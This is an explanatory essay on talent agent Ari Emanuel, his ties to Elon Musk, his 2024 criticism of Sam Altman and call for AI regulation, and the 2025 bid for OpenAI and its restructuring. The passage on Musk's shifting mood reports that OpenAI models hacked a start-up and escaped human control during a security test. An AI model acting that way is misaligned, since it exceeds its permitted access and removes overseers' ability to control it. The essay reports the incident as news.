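# Ari Emanuel on Sam Altman, OpenAI and the regulation of AI

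## Who Ari Emanuel is and how he is connected to Elon Musk and OpenAI

Ari Emanuel is an American talent agent and entertainment executive who co-founded the sports and entertainment company Endeavor in 1995. He was its chief executive in June 2024, when he called Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, a "con man" and said that AI needs "rails" around it. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Hollywood tycoon Ari Emanuel blasts OpenAI’s Sam Altman* that he made the remarks at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado.

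Emanuel is not a technologist, and in September 2025 he told an audience that he did not know enough about AI. But he knows many of the people involved and has a financial stake in how the technology develops. His agency represents actors and writers whose work and faces AI companies would like to use. He has been friends with Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later became its rival, since the 2000s.

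### From the mailroom to TKO

Emanuel moved to Los Angeles in 1987 and took an entry-level job in the mailroom of Creative Artists Agency (CAA). Talent agencies find work and negotiate contracts for performers, writers and athletes in return for a commission. In CBS News' *Superagent Ari Emanuel* (2026), he described fetching food, copying scripts and driving around the city twice a day to deliver them. *Hi, It’s Ari @#$%ing Emanuel, and I plan to shake up Hollywood* (Lashinsky, 2013) quoted Les Moonves, the head of CBS, recalling that Emanuel got to know everybody on his rounds. Emanuel later worked at InterTalent and International Creative Management (ICM) and specialised in television, which was less glamorous than film but had far more work to sell. In 1995 he and a handful of ICM colleagues left to start Endeavor.

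Endeavor merged with the much older William Morris Agency in 2009 to form WME. By 2013, according to Lashinsky, nobody in Hollywood still called it a merger; people spoke of a takeover, because Emanuel and his co-chief executive, Patrick Whitesell, had cleared out much of William Morris's old management.

The enlarged agency had revenues of roughly $400 million in 2012, but it owned very little. Most of what an agency earns goes to its agents, and an unhappy agent can leave and set up elsewhere. Emanuel therefore bought assets that the company would keep even if its agents left. The first funding came from Silver Lake, a private equity firm that specialises in technology, which paid about $250 million in 2012 for 31% of WME.

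With Silver Lake's backing, WME bought IMG, a sports agency and events business. In *Ari Emanuel on the Future of Entertainment*, an All-In Podcast interview recorded on stage in September 2025, Emanuel said the company then realised that it could own events and leagues as well as represent them. It began with a bull-riding circuit that made about $3 million a year. In 2016 it bought the much larger Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), which promotes mixed martial arts. Critics thought the price was far too high, but Emanuel says one new broadcasting contract made it look cheap. The parent company took back the name Endeavor in 2017, and WME became the name of the agency inside it.

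Endeavor had more trouble winning over stock market investors. It called off a listing in 2019 the day before trading was due to start, then went public in April 2021 and raised $511 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Silver Lake takes Endeavor private in $25bn deal, rebrands it WME Group*. No Hollywood company of its kind had gone public before. The trade site TheWrap reported around then that Endeavor had been losing money heavily, and that some insiders thought it needed the listing to survive. The Los Angeles Times (2024) called the payoff from Emanuel's acquisitions "a mixed bag". Emanuel has criticized the company's structure, though not the acquisitions themselves, telling the All-In hosts that building a conglomerate was his big mistake because investors did not understand it.

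He then broke the company up. In September 2023 Endeavor combined the UFC with the wrestling company WWE to form TKO, a separately listed company that Endeavor controlled and investors could value purely as a sports business. In April 2024 Silver Lake agreed to buy the rest of Endeavor for $27.50 a share, 55% above the price before the prospect of a deal affected it. The Ankler, a Hollywood newsletter, noted that Silver Lake already held 71% of the votes, and blamed Emanuel's impatience for Endeavor's retreat from the stock market. The deal is usually reported as worth $25 billion, which is the value of the whole enterprise including its debts. Silver Lake put the value of the shares alone at $13 billion when it announced the deal.

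The Aspen remark therefore came after the agreement but before Silver Lake (2025) completed the sale on 24 March 2025. Emanuel then stepped down as chief executive, and Endeavor's representation business took the name WME Group. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), which worked on the transaction, listed him among the executives who rolled their shares over into the private company, so he did not cash out completely. Fore (2025), in *Like Bill Gates, this sports billionaire says a 3-day work week is*, cited a Bloomberg estimate from February 2025 that his fortune exceeded $1 billion.

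As of late 2026, Emanuel is executive chair and chief executive of TKO and executive chairman of WME Group. According to *Ari Emanuel*, the Harry Walker Agency's speaker-booking page for him, he is also founder and principal investor of MARI, a live-events company.

### How an agency earns money, and why a performer's image matters to it

An agency's standard commission is 10% of what a client is paid, though Lashinsky noted that everything is negotiable. For decades agencies also made money from television by assembling several of their clients into a show, called a "package", and collecting fees from the production that could continue for years. Silver Lake's Egon Durban told Lashinsky that these long-running payments protected his investment if agents left. The payments have since dwindled. In 2021, after a long dispute with the Writers Guild of America, WME agreed to phase out packaging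 fees.

Emanuel told the All-In hosts that as television ratings fell, manufacturers could no longer reach buyers through commercials alone, so they began to offer celebrities part-ownership of products such as drinks, perfume and food. WME set up a unit for such deals about ten years before the interview. When Silver Lake took over Endeavor, WME Group consisted of the agency, a marketing firm that arranges brand partnerships, a licensing business called IMG Licensing, and Pantheon Media Group, which makes unscripted programmes, according to TicketNews' *Silver Lake Completes Takeover of Endeavor in $25 Billion Deal* (2025). The agency, the licensing business and Pantheon were still part of the group in July 2026, according to Manfredi's *WME Group Promotes Marie Sheehy to EVP, Corporate Communications Head* (2026).

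All of this income depends on the client being able to say no. A perfume maker pays to use an actor's face because it may not use it without permission. A person's legal right to decide who may make commercial use of their face, voice and name is called the right of publicity, or likeness rights. Generative AI weakens that control in practice, because a company can now make a digital replica, a computer-made imitation of a real person's face, voice or performance, without bringing the person into a studio. If the company does so without asking, the performer gets no fee and the agency gets no 10% commission. If it has to ask, the replica can be licensed too, which could be lucrative because a replica can be used in several places at once and without breaks.

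So an agency has a strong reason to want rules that require permission and payment, but no particular reason to want less AI. Emanuel's call for limits on AI happens to suit his firm, though many people with no financial stake have made the same call.

Emanuel no longer runs the agency day to day, but he told the All-In hosts that he still works for clients such as Martin Scorsese, Dwayne Johnson and Aaron Sorkin. He said he does so partly because it keeps him talking to Netflix, Amazon and YouTube, which TKO needs as buyers for its fights. He also has political connections. His brother Rahm was Barack Obama's chief of staff, and Emanuel himself represented Donald Trump before Trump became president.

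### The friendship with Musk

Emanuel says his friendship with Musk began over an electric car. After the attacks of September 2001, he gave up his Ferrari and bought a Prius, which he did not much like. He read an article about the electric car that Musk's company Tesla was planning and called Musk, who answered his own phone. Musk came to his office. Emanuel ordered one of the first Teslas, number 11 as he remembers it, and told the All-In hosts that he still owns it.

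That story comes from his own memory, but other people also describe the two men being together soon afterwards. Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, told Lashinsky about a meeting with Musk and Google's Larry Page in 2009 at the factory of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Emanuel came up behind Parker, grabbed him by the shoulders, shook him and demanded to know why Parker had not answered his emails. In January 2013 Musk spoke at WME's annual staff retreat. Hetzner described Musk as a close friend of Emanuel's, and Emanuel has hosted Musk in Greece.

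The tie was also formal for about a year, after Musk joined Endeavor's board when the company went public in the spring of 2021. This was unusual because he rarely sat on the board of a company he did not own, as TheWrap's *Elon Musk Resigns From Endeavor Board of Directors* noted. His name was useful to a business that was asking investors for patience. He resigned effective 30 June 2022, and Endeavor did not replace him. The company told regulators that he was not leaving over any disagreement about its operations or policies, according to The National's *Elon Musk to resign from Endeavor’s board* (2022). Companies often use that wording, so it proves little on its own, but nothing in the later history of the friendship suggests a quarrel.

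Emanuel has long admired Musk openly. In 2021 he told The New Yorker that people would remember Musk and Steve Jobs, but not businessmen like himself. In the week of the All-In interview, he had visited Musk's humanoid robots because he wanted to stage a UFC fight between them. Afterwards he repeated Musk's claim that one robot does the work of five people, runs around the clock and causes no personnel problems. He called this an incredible argument and Musk a genius, but did not say that he had checked the figures with anyone else. Some of what Emanuel says about the future of AI is therefore a repetition of Musk's view, and Musk has companies to promote. The friendship has also led to business. In February 2025 Emanuel's investment firm backed Musk's bid for OpenAI, TheWrap reported.

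Emanuel published a memoir, *Roll the Calls*, on 22 September 2026. Associated Press' *Ari Emanuel’s ‘fiery, furious’ memoir to be released this fall* (2026) named his collaborator as J.R. Moehringer, who had also worked on Prince Harry's book. The publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *Roll the Calls* (2026), bills it as a New York Times bestseller. In an interview about the book, WNYC's *Ari Emanuel on Donald Trump, Elon Musk, and Mixing Business with Politics*, he called Musk an "incredible human being" but said he was disappointed that Trump, with whom he has done business, had enriched himself in office.

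The book needs some caution as a source. Waxman (2026), in *Ari Emanuel Tours His Book and Hollywood Yawns*, wrote that even Emanuel's friends were talking about its errors and his hypocrisies. Her column is hostile opinion, and gossip among friends is weak evidence that any particular page is wrong. Still, Emanuel's picture of himself does not always match other people's. Klein (2026), reviewing the memoir in *Ari Emanuel has written a memoir and no one is safe*, quoted him insisting that money is not what gets him up at four in the morning. In his brother Ezekiel's earlier memoir, which Lashinsky drew on, the young Ari tells a favourite teacher that he wants to make a lot of money.

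### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without having to earn a return for shareholders. Musk left in 2018, though according to legal filings that Hetzner cited, he contributed more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company to raise the large sums its research required. The first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in. Any returns above the cap would belong to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, with help from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left. When Emanuel speaks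 of "the charity", he means the OpenAI nonprofit.

Emanuel had no part in any of these events. Any inside knowledge he has of them likely came from Musk, who by then was a competitor of OpenAI as well as a disappointed donor. Musk started an AI company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI early in 2024, a few months before Emanuel went to Aspen.

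## The June 2024 Aspen interview: distrust of Altman and a call for government rules

Emanuel went to Aspen to discuss leadership, dealmaking and the entertainment industry's next big bets, rather than AI, according to the programme page for his session, Aspen Ideas Festival's *King of the Deal* (2024). He spoke to a packed room on the afternoon of Friday 28 June 2024. Tina Brown interviewed him. She was the founding editor of The Daily Beast and was curating the festival for the first time. AllSides' *CEO Ariel Emanuel in conversation at Aspen Ideas Festival* (2024) quoted him describing his work as supplying content and charging as much as he can for it.

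Brown asked Emanuel for his thoughts on AI and on the reassurances that innovators such as Altman give about it, according to Business Insider India's *One of the most powerful men in entertainment* (2024). Altman had offered some of those reassurances at the same festival two days earlier. According to the Aspen Ideas Festival notes, he appeared with his friend Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, in a session moderated by the NBC anchor Lester Holt. Altman said there that the industry needed to learn how to make safe technology, and that this would take an "ongoing dialogue with society".

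Emanuel began his answer by calling Musk a friend and saying that they disagree about many things but not about the risks of AI. He said that if Musk was nervous, everyone else should be too. He then called Altman a con man, because OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and Altman was "now making a lot of money". He saw no reason to trust Altman or "these people". He said that people like Altman are probably very intelligent, but he doubted that they had weighed the good against the bad. He also said that society needs AI, but that it must have guardrails and the government would have to intervene.

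Hetzner also reported that Emanuel repeated a comparison Musk had once made between people and dogs, and asked what society will be like "when there's no purpose". Neither journalist printed the whole exchange, so it is unclear where in his answer Emanuel made the comparison. The festival put most of its 2024 sessions on video, according to Aspen Journalism's *Masterminds mull in the mountains*, but its page for this one has no recording or transcript.

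Emanuel was giving an unscripted reply in a conversation about something else, so it would be unfair to expect a worked-out policy from it. But he meant the accusation against Altman, whom he called a "phony" in February 2025, as TheWrap's *Ari Emanuel Slams Sam Altman as ‘Phony’ for ‘Cheating’ OpenAI’s Original Mission* reported.

### Altman's money and Altman's honesty

Emanuel's case against Altman was that Musk "gave him a lot of money" for a nonprofit and that Altman was now getting rich. Musk's $44 million went to the OpenAI nonprofit, not to Altman. Musk continued to donate for over a year after OpenAI set up its capped-profit company.

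OpenAI replied to Musk in March 2024 and published some of his old emails. It said Musk, then a donor, had agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit business, and had wanted to own a majority of it and be its chief executive. OpenAI chose the emails while Musk was suing it, so they may leave out relevant context, but they still make it hard to argue that he didn't know OpenAI might stop being purely a charity.

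The claim about Altman's earnings was mostly wrong when Emanuel made it. Altman held no OpenAI shares directly, as Business Insider India noted when it reported the remarks. OpenAI disclosed that he had a small indirect interest through a fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee under oath that he had no equity and that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance. OpenAI's nonprofit reported his pay for that year as about $76,000 in its tax filing. Bloomberg estimated his fortune at $2 billion, but it came from his investments in other companies.

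A more careful critic could have said that Altman stood to gain from OpenAI in roundabout ways. In May 2024, for instance, OpenAI agreed a deal to use posts from the discussion site Reddit, in which Altman was a large shareholder. (OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the result.)

Emanuel was more accurate about the company. In late September 2024, three months after Aspen, Altman said publicly that OpenAI was considering converting to a for-profit company. Press reports at the time suggested that he might receive a stake, but he did not get one when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

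None of this amounts to a con. An organisation can change how it raises money for honest reasons, and Altman has said that OpenAI had to offer equity partly to attract and keep staff. A con man sets out to mislead people, or at least misleads them along the way. The evidence that Altman did either comes mainly from people who worked with him, and little of it concerns Musk's donations.

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", a phrase that Reformed Journal (2026) quoted in its review of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove him, gave a fuller account in May 2024, a month before Aspen. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented things and sometimes lied outright. As examples, she said that the directors had learned about the release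 of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the company's start-up fund.

Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, answered that the law firm WilmerHale had already reviewed the dismissal and found that the board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Taylor's answer does not really contradict Toner, since a chief executive can mislead the board even if what he tells investors is accurate.

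Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath in October 2025. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had also voted to dismiss Altman. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also said that much of his material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked it with other people it concerned. His testimony supported Toner's general account, but it was based partly on hearsay.

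Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products. He and Sutskever had led a team working on how people could keep control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. Hetzner wrote that scientists including Leike accused Altman of breaking a key promise to fund the research. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Breaking the promise wouldn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had lied when it made it, since priorities change. But the broken promise may matter more to the public than what Altman told his directors, because it was about safety and OpenAI had made it to everyone.

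Emanuel based his accusation on the claim that Altman tricked Musk. There is not much evidence for that, but there is decent evidence that Altman was not honest with his own board.

It is also unclear how much Altman's character should matter. He said in 2023 that people should not trust any one AI company or chief executive without evidence that they deserve it. Aronoff (2026) argued in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and morals instead of regulating their companies. The coverage of Emanuel somewhat supports her argument, since he insulted Altman and asked for government rules in the same answer, and the headlines were about the insult. The case for rules would be much the same if Altman were scrupulously honest, because someone less honest could succeed him.

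### Relying on Musk's judgment

"If he's nervous, then we should be nervous" is an appeal to authority, which is reasonable for a layman if the authority knows the subject and has no reason to exaggerate. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and whose companies build AI systems, knows more about AI than Emanuel does. He was also warning about it in 2014, years before he had a rival product to sell.

Emanuel was frightened by something Musk had once said to him about his dogs: "You're the dog to the AI". A dog may live comfortably, but its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies. The fear is therefore about losing control, even to an AI that treats people kindly. Hetzner connected it to the worry of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others that companies will go beyond matching human intelligence and build far superior machines.

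The comparison with dogs is incomplete as an argument. It describes what life might be like under a much more capable AI, but gives no reason to think such an AI would end up in charge. People are also still deciding how to build and train AI systems, whereas dogs had no say in what their owners were like. That difference is a reason to set limits early, so it arguably supports Emanuel's case better than the comparison does.

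Musk's motives are harder to judge. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He had registered xAI the same month. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024, a few weeks before Emanuel spoke. It would have gained from anything that slowed OpenAI or damaged its reputation.

But in August 2024 Musk supported a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill, which would also have applied to Musk's own company, xAI. People do not usually ask for rules on their own business to keep up a pretence, so Musk's fear was probably real, even though it did not stop him from competing.

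Musk's opinion of Altman deserves less weight than his opinion of AI, because his quarrel with Altman had become personal. He had sued OpenAI in February 2024 and dropped the case on 11 June, less than three weeks before Emanuel spoke. The quarrel was still personal in October 2026, when Altman called Musk a "bully" but said that he would "of course" work with him again (Welch, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’*). Emanuel did not separate Musk's two opinions. He also relied on Musk's word while saying that he did not trust "these people", the makers of AI, though Musk is one of them.

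Musk's mood has not been a steady guide either. In July 2026 he said to "enjoy the ride" on AI, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). He recorded that interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test. Anyone who had followed Emanuel's advice and taken their cue from Musk would have relaxed just before that disclosure, though Musk may well have been as worried as ever and simply resigned to it.

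### Who should have to prove that AI is worth the risk

Emanuel's next point does not depend on Musk. He said that he had thought of "a whole host of stuff that's bad", and that he did not believe AI's makers had calculated that the good outweighed it. He admitted that he does not know enough about AI, but this hardly weakens his point, because a patient can ask a drug company for its trial results without knowing any chemistry.

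Drug regulation is a useful comparison. US law requires a company to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The company knows the most about the product and profits from it, while patients suffer any side effects. AI companies are in a similar position, except that many of the people who might lose work or be harmed by a dangerous system would not be their customers.

A drug trial, however, tests one product for one illness. Nobody can add up all the good and bad effects of a general-purpose technology in advance, and nobody could have for electricity or the internet. Waiting could also do harm, if AI would have helped to find a treatment sooner. Taken literally, Emanuel's demand would stop AI development, which he said he did not want. A more workable rule would require a company to show outsiders, before it releases a model, that the model passes tests for particular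 dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon. The company would then bear the burden of proof for testable risks, and the rest would be left to ordinary politics.

Altman's remarks at Aspen implied a different approach, in which companies and the public work out together what is safe as the products develop. He has since talked more openly about the downsides of AI. In September 2026 he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A few weeks later he told Politico what trade-offs he thinks people should accept to develop AI, a view that Forster's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (2026) called chilling. Talking about trade-offs at least acknowledges that there are downsides to weigh, but it does not answer Emanuel's objection that the people weighing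 them are the ones who want to go ahead.

No safety test could settle Emanuel's question about purpose. He seems to have been imagining a world in which AI does most of the work and people have lost whatever their jobs gave them besides money. Musk expects something similar. Fortune (2025) reported his prediction that work will be optional in less than 20 years and that people will be able to have anything they can think of. Such abundance would solve the problem of income, but Emanuel was asking about purpose. How bad the loss would be depends on how many people get their sense of purpose from paid work and how easily they could find it elsewhere, and he offered no view on either.

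He later sounded much more cheerful. In his All-In Podcast interview, he predicted a three-day working week with full employment and a lot of free time. The introduction to New York magazine's *Ari Emanuel* (2026) described him as "betting on a post-work utopia". The two positions are compatible, since people with a three-day week still have jobs. But by then he was building a business that would sell entertainment to people with free time, and he had stopped presenting that time as a danger.

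### Rails, and who would set them

Emanuel presented regulation as a condition for going ahead with AI. He did not want to "stifle innovation", he knew that many people in Silicon Valley dislike government interference, and he conceded that the government's record with guardrails was not great. He still wanted the government involved because he thought the technology was changing fast and needed long thought about "what can and can't happen".

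A festival panel on teenagers and social media described part of that record, complaining that the United States had passed no regulation of online platforms since 1996, when Congress freed them from most legal liability for what their users post. This slightly overstates a real pattern. Aspen Journalism noted that the Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by a huge majority a month after the festival and then stalled in the House of Representatives. In that case, Congress failed to act rather than passing a bad law. Emanuel did not say whether he meant that Congress moves too slowly, which would be a good reason to start on AI early, or that it writes bad laws, which would be a reason to hesitate.

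Much of the industry already agreed with Emanuel in general terms. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the same festival that AI would need safety regulation and compared it to the rules that followed the invention of the car. Altman had gone further in May 2023, proposing to the Senate a federal agency to license the most powerful models. The Reformed Journal reviewer called Altman's appeals for regulation "dubious", and companies often welcome rules in principle and then fight the ones that legislators write. So Emanuel's call for rules does not set him apart from Altman. The disagreements are about what the rules would require, which Emanuel did not discuss.

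Emanuel mentioned both losing control of an AI and mass unemployment, and asked for one set of rails. He did not say which risks the government should deal with first, which body should do it, or whether that body could stop a company from releasing a product. The choice of body and its powers depends on the risk. To deal with loss of control, the government needs technical staff who can test models and the power to block them. Testing would not help with mass unemployment, which calls for taxes, benefits and labour law.

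Emanuel left open what form the rules should take, and federal proposals since then have differed widely. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to put their systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. That month Senator Ted Cruz introduced one that would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from existing federal rules. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking his advisers for a national standard to override them. *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* (Cheng, 2026) reports that by September 2026 a former Anthropic employee's warning had set off another argument about whether AI could kill everyone, while calls for oversight grew. Emanuel's words fit the Hawley and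 Blumenthal bill best, because he wanted limits on the technology itself. But a supporter of a far weaker law could quote his line about innovation, and he did not indicate whether states should be free to write their own rules.

Regulation did not come up when Emanuel appeared on stage with the All-In hosts in September 2025, although one of them, David Sacks, was then the White House's adviser on AI. They talked about robots, the working week and television.

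## Emanuel's investments: the 2025 bid for OpenAI and a company for live events

Emanuel has twice invested, or offered to invest, in line with his views on AI. In February 2025 his investment firm joined a $97.4 billion bid, led by Musk, for the nonprofit's controlling interest in OpenAI's business. Later that year he launched MARI, a company that owns live events, because he expects people to want more of them as AI spreads.

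### The offer and the refusal

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would give up control in return for shares. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles, said press reports had put the nonprofit's compensation at $30 billion to $40 billion. She was speaking on 80,000 Hours' podcast *Emergency pod* the day after Musk made his offer.

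Musk's lawyer sent that offer to OpenAI's board on 10 February 2025. The bidders included Musk's AI company xAI, several investment firms and Emanuel Capital Management, according to the counterclaims OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk in April. OpenAI did not say how much Emanuel had committed.

Emanuel defended the bid three days later at a live show of the economics podcast Freakonomics Radio. TheWrap reported that he accused Altman of spreading misconceptions about it. Emanuel said the group wanted to buy the charity's "majority share (call it 51%)" of the for-profit business, not the charity itself, and that the charity would receive the $97.4 billion. This was a useful correction, because a charity can sell its assets but cannot itself be owned.

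The 51% was a simplification, because the nonprofit had control and a claim on profits above the investors' caps, not a 51% shareholding. Taken literally, his figure implies that the offer valued all of OpenAI at about $191 billion. Investors had valued it at $157 billion in October 2024, but by February SoftBank was discussing an investment at $260 billion. A 51% share would have been worth about $80 billion at the first valuation and $133 billion at the second, so the bid was generous by the first and too low by the second. Chan Loui also thought this might be the case.

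Altman refused on the day of the offer, in a post on X that jokingly proposed to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion instead. The next day he said Musk was acting from insecurity and he wished Musk would compete by building a better product. On Wednesday 12 February, Musk's lawyers told a federal court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI's board halted the conversion. Otherwise, they wrote, the charity should get what an independent buyer would pay. The board unanimously rejected the bid on Friday 14 February, the day after Emanuel spoke.

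### Was Altman cheating the charity?

Emanuel called Altman a "phony" who was trying to get away with cheating the charity. His main reason was that Altman was "on both sides of the negotiating table". Altman would benefit as chief executive of the business if it bought out the nonprofit cheaply, but he also had a duty as a director of the nonprofit to get it a good price.

Emanuel exaggerated when he said that Altman controlled the nonprofit's board, where Altman had one of ten votes. But of the other nine directors, only Adam D'Angelo had been on the board when it dismissed Altman in 2023. The other eight joined after the attempt to remove him had failed, and they knew what had happened to the people behind it.

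Altman's reply on X also helped Emanuel's case. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that her immediate reaction was "it's not up to you", because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board. She thought Altman had slipped, and noticed that his later statements referred to the board. She also thought OpenAI's test of a director's independence was too narrow. Directors who owned no equity in OpenAI counted as independent, even if they had an interest in a company that did business with it.

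In his other argument, Emanuel said that the business had revenue of $200 million in 2022, when the charity received $44,485, and $1.6 billion in 2023, when the charity received $5 million. By his figures, the charity received about 0.02% of revenue in 2022 and 0.3% in 2023.

The 2022 receipts look right, since the nonprofit reported revenue of about $45,000 for that year. The revenue figures are less reliable. Press reports in early 2023 put OpenAI's 2022 revenue at about $30 million and its forecast for 2023 at $200 million. The $1.6 billion matches a reported annualised rate for the end of 2023. That rate is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds the year's actual revenue. If 2022 revenue was $30 million, the charity's share rises to 0.15%, which is still tiny.

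But the nonprofit's tiny share of revenue is not evidence of cheating. OpenAI was losing money in both years and had no profits to pass on. Because of the caps, the nonprofit could expect large payments only if the business became enormously profitable. Shares in a young company that pays no dividend can still be valuable, because buyers are paying for future profits and for control. Emanuel's group evidently thought so, since it offered $97.4 billion for an interest that had brought in $5 million the year before last.

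The figures show that the nonprofit had very little money of its own for supervising a fast-growing business. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it differs from Emanuel's.

### What the board owed the charity

Once OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would give up its interest for compensation, Chan Loui said, the board had to consider unsolicited bids. It did not have to accept the highest bid, but had to compare the price, the buyer's credibility and the effect on the nonprofit's legal purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. (OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence" for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) The attorneys general of California and Delaware would then review the board's decision.

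OpenAI's own plan was weak on the question of charitable purpose, because it would have turned the nonprofit into a foundation supporting health care, education and science. Chan Loui, a specialist in the field, explained that a charity may change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and that the new one must then be as close to the old as possible. OpenAI could argue that nonprofit control had become impracticable because investors would not put in enough money while it lasted. She called that "a very tough hurdle", since the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit people and not simply to build it first. She broadly agreed with Emanuel, who said it was hard to see how OpenAI's plan would further the charity's mission.

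The same objection applies to his own bid. Chan Loui described the nonprofit's position inside OpenAI as "in a way priceless", because it could direct the development of the technology instead of merely commenting on it. If the nonprofit had sold its controlling interest to Musk's group, it would have had much more money than under OpenAI's plan and could have kept its original purpose on paper, but it would still have lost control of OpenAI. Someone who believed that control was essential to the mission should have opposed both deals.

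Musk's company xAI competed with OpenAI, and the purchase would have given him a large stake in two of the leading AI companies. Chan Loui expected this to raise antitrust problems, though she could not guess how the Trump administration would handle them. A board with a duty to humanity could also reasonably have asked whether xAI was a safe owner. In its counterclaims, OpenAI, which was not a neutral judge, cited a 2024 study of AI companies' risk management that rated xAI zero out of five. OpenAI's directors could have had doubts about selling to Musk even if they did not trust Altman.

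OpenAI called the bid a sham. It said that the letter contained no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. Ron Baron, whose fund also joined the bid, told CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. OpenAI said that Baron had suggested the aim was to get "behind the wall" through legal discovery, and that the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks. All of this comes from one side of a lawsuit, and Baron's remarks are weak evidence of why Emanuel joined. Still, within two days Musk offered to drop the bid, so he probably cared at least as much about stopping the conversion as about buying anything.

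He also stood to gain if the conversion was delayed. Chan Loui noted that OpenAI would have to repay investors about $6 billion if it did not complete the conversion within two years.

Even an insincere bid could have helped the charity, though. OpenAI complained that Musk was artificially raising the minimum price for the nonprofit's interest. A higher price would have been bad for OpenAI's other investors, but the nonprofit would have received the money. Chan Loui said most people thought Musk was acting strategically to force OpenAI to pay closer to $100 billion. If so, the bid could achieve much of what Emanuel said he wanted even if it failed.

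### What the charity got in the end

OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control in May 2025. In October it converted the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

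This was a better deal than Musk's group had offered. The shares were worth a third more than the $97.4 billion bid, and the Foundation kept control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's valuation in May 2026 at $852 billion. The Foundation's holding has shrunk to about 22.5% as OpenAI has issued new shares, but at that valuation it would be worth about $190 billion, nearly twice the bid. Cash would have been safer, since the Foundation cannot easily sell so many shares and their price may fall. The directors who voted in February 2025 also could not have known how fast the valuation would rise.

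Emanuel could reply that the charity did well because people objected to OpenAI's plans. In December 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, and the reported compensation was less than a third of what the nonprofit finally received. By May 2025 OpenAI had faced Musk's lawsuit and bid, protests from charities and former employees, and questions from two attorneys general. OpenAI said it changed its plan after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general. The attorneys general are the most likely cause of the change because they had the legal power to block the conversion, but the bid gave them a figure to compare with OpenAI's plan.

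His complaint about the negotiating table still has some merit. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise.

### The lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit made the same accusation as Emanuel. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Musk had created a charitable trust by donating $38 million in OpenAI's early years, and that OpenAI had breached it when it began to pursue profit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI answered that Altman had never made Musk an enforceable promise about the company's structure and that the restructuring had followed a procedure approved by California's attorney general, according to The Next Web's *Jury deliberations to begin in OpenAI nonprofit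 trial*.

OpenAI won the case on 18 May 2026. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. According to Fortune (2026), she said that there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

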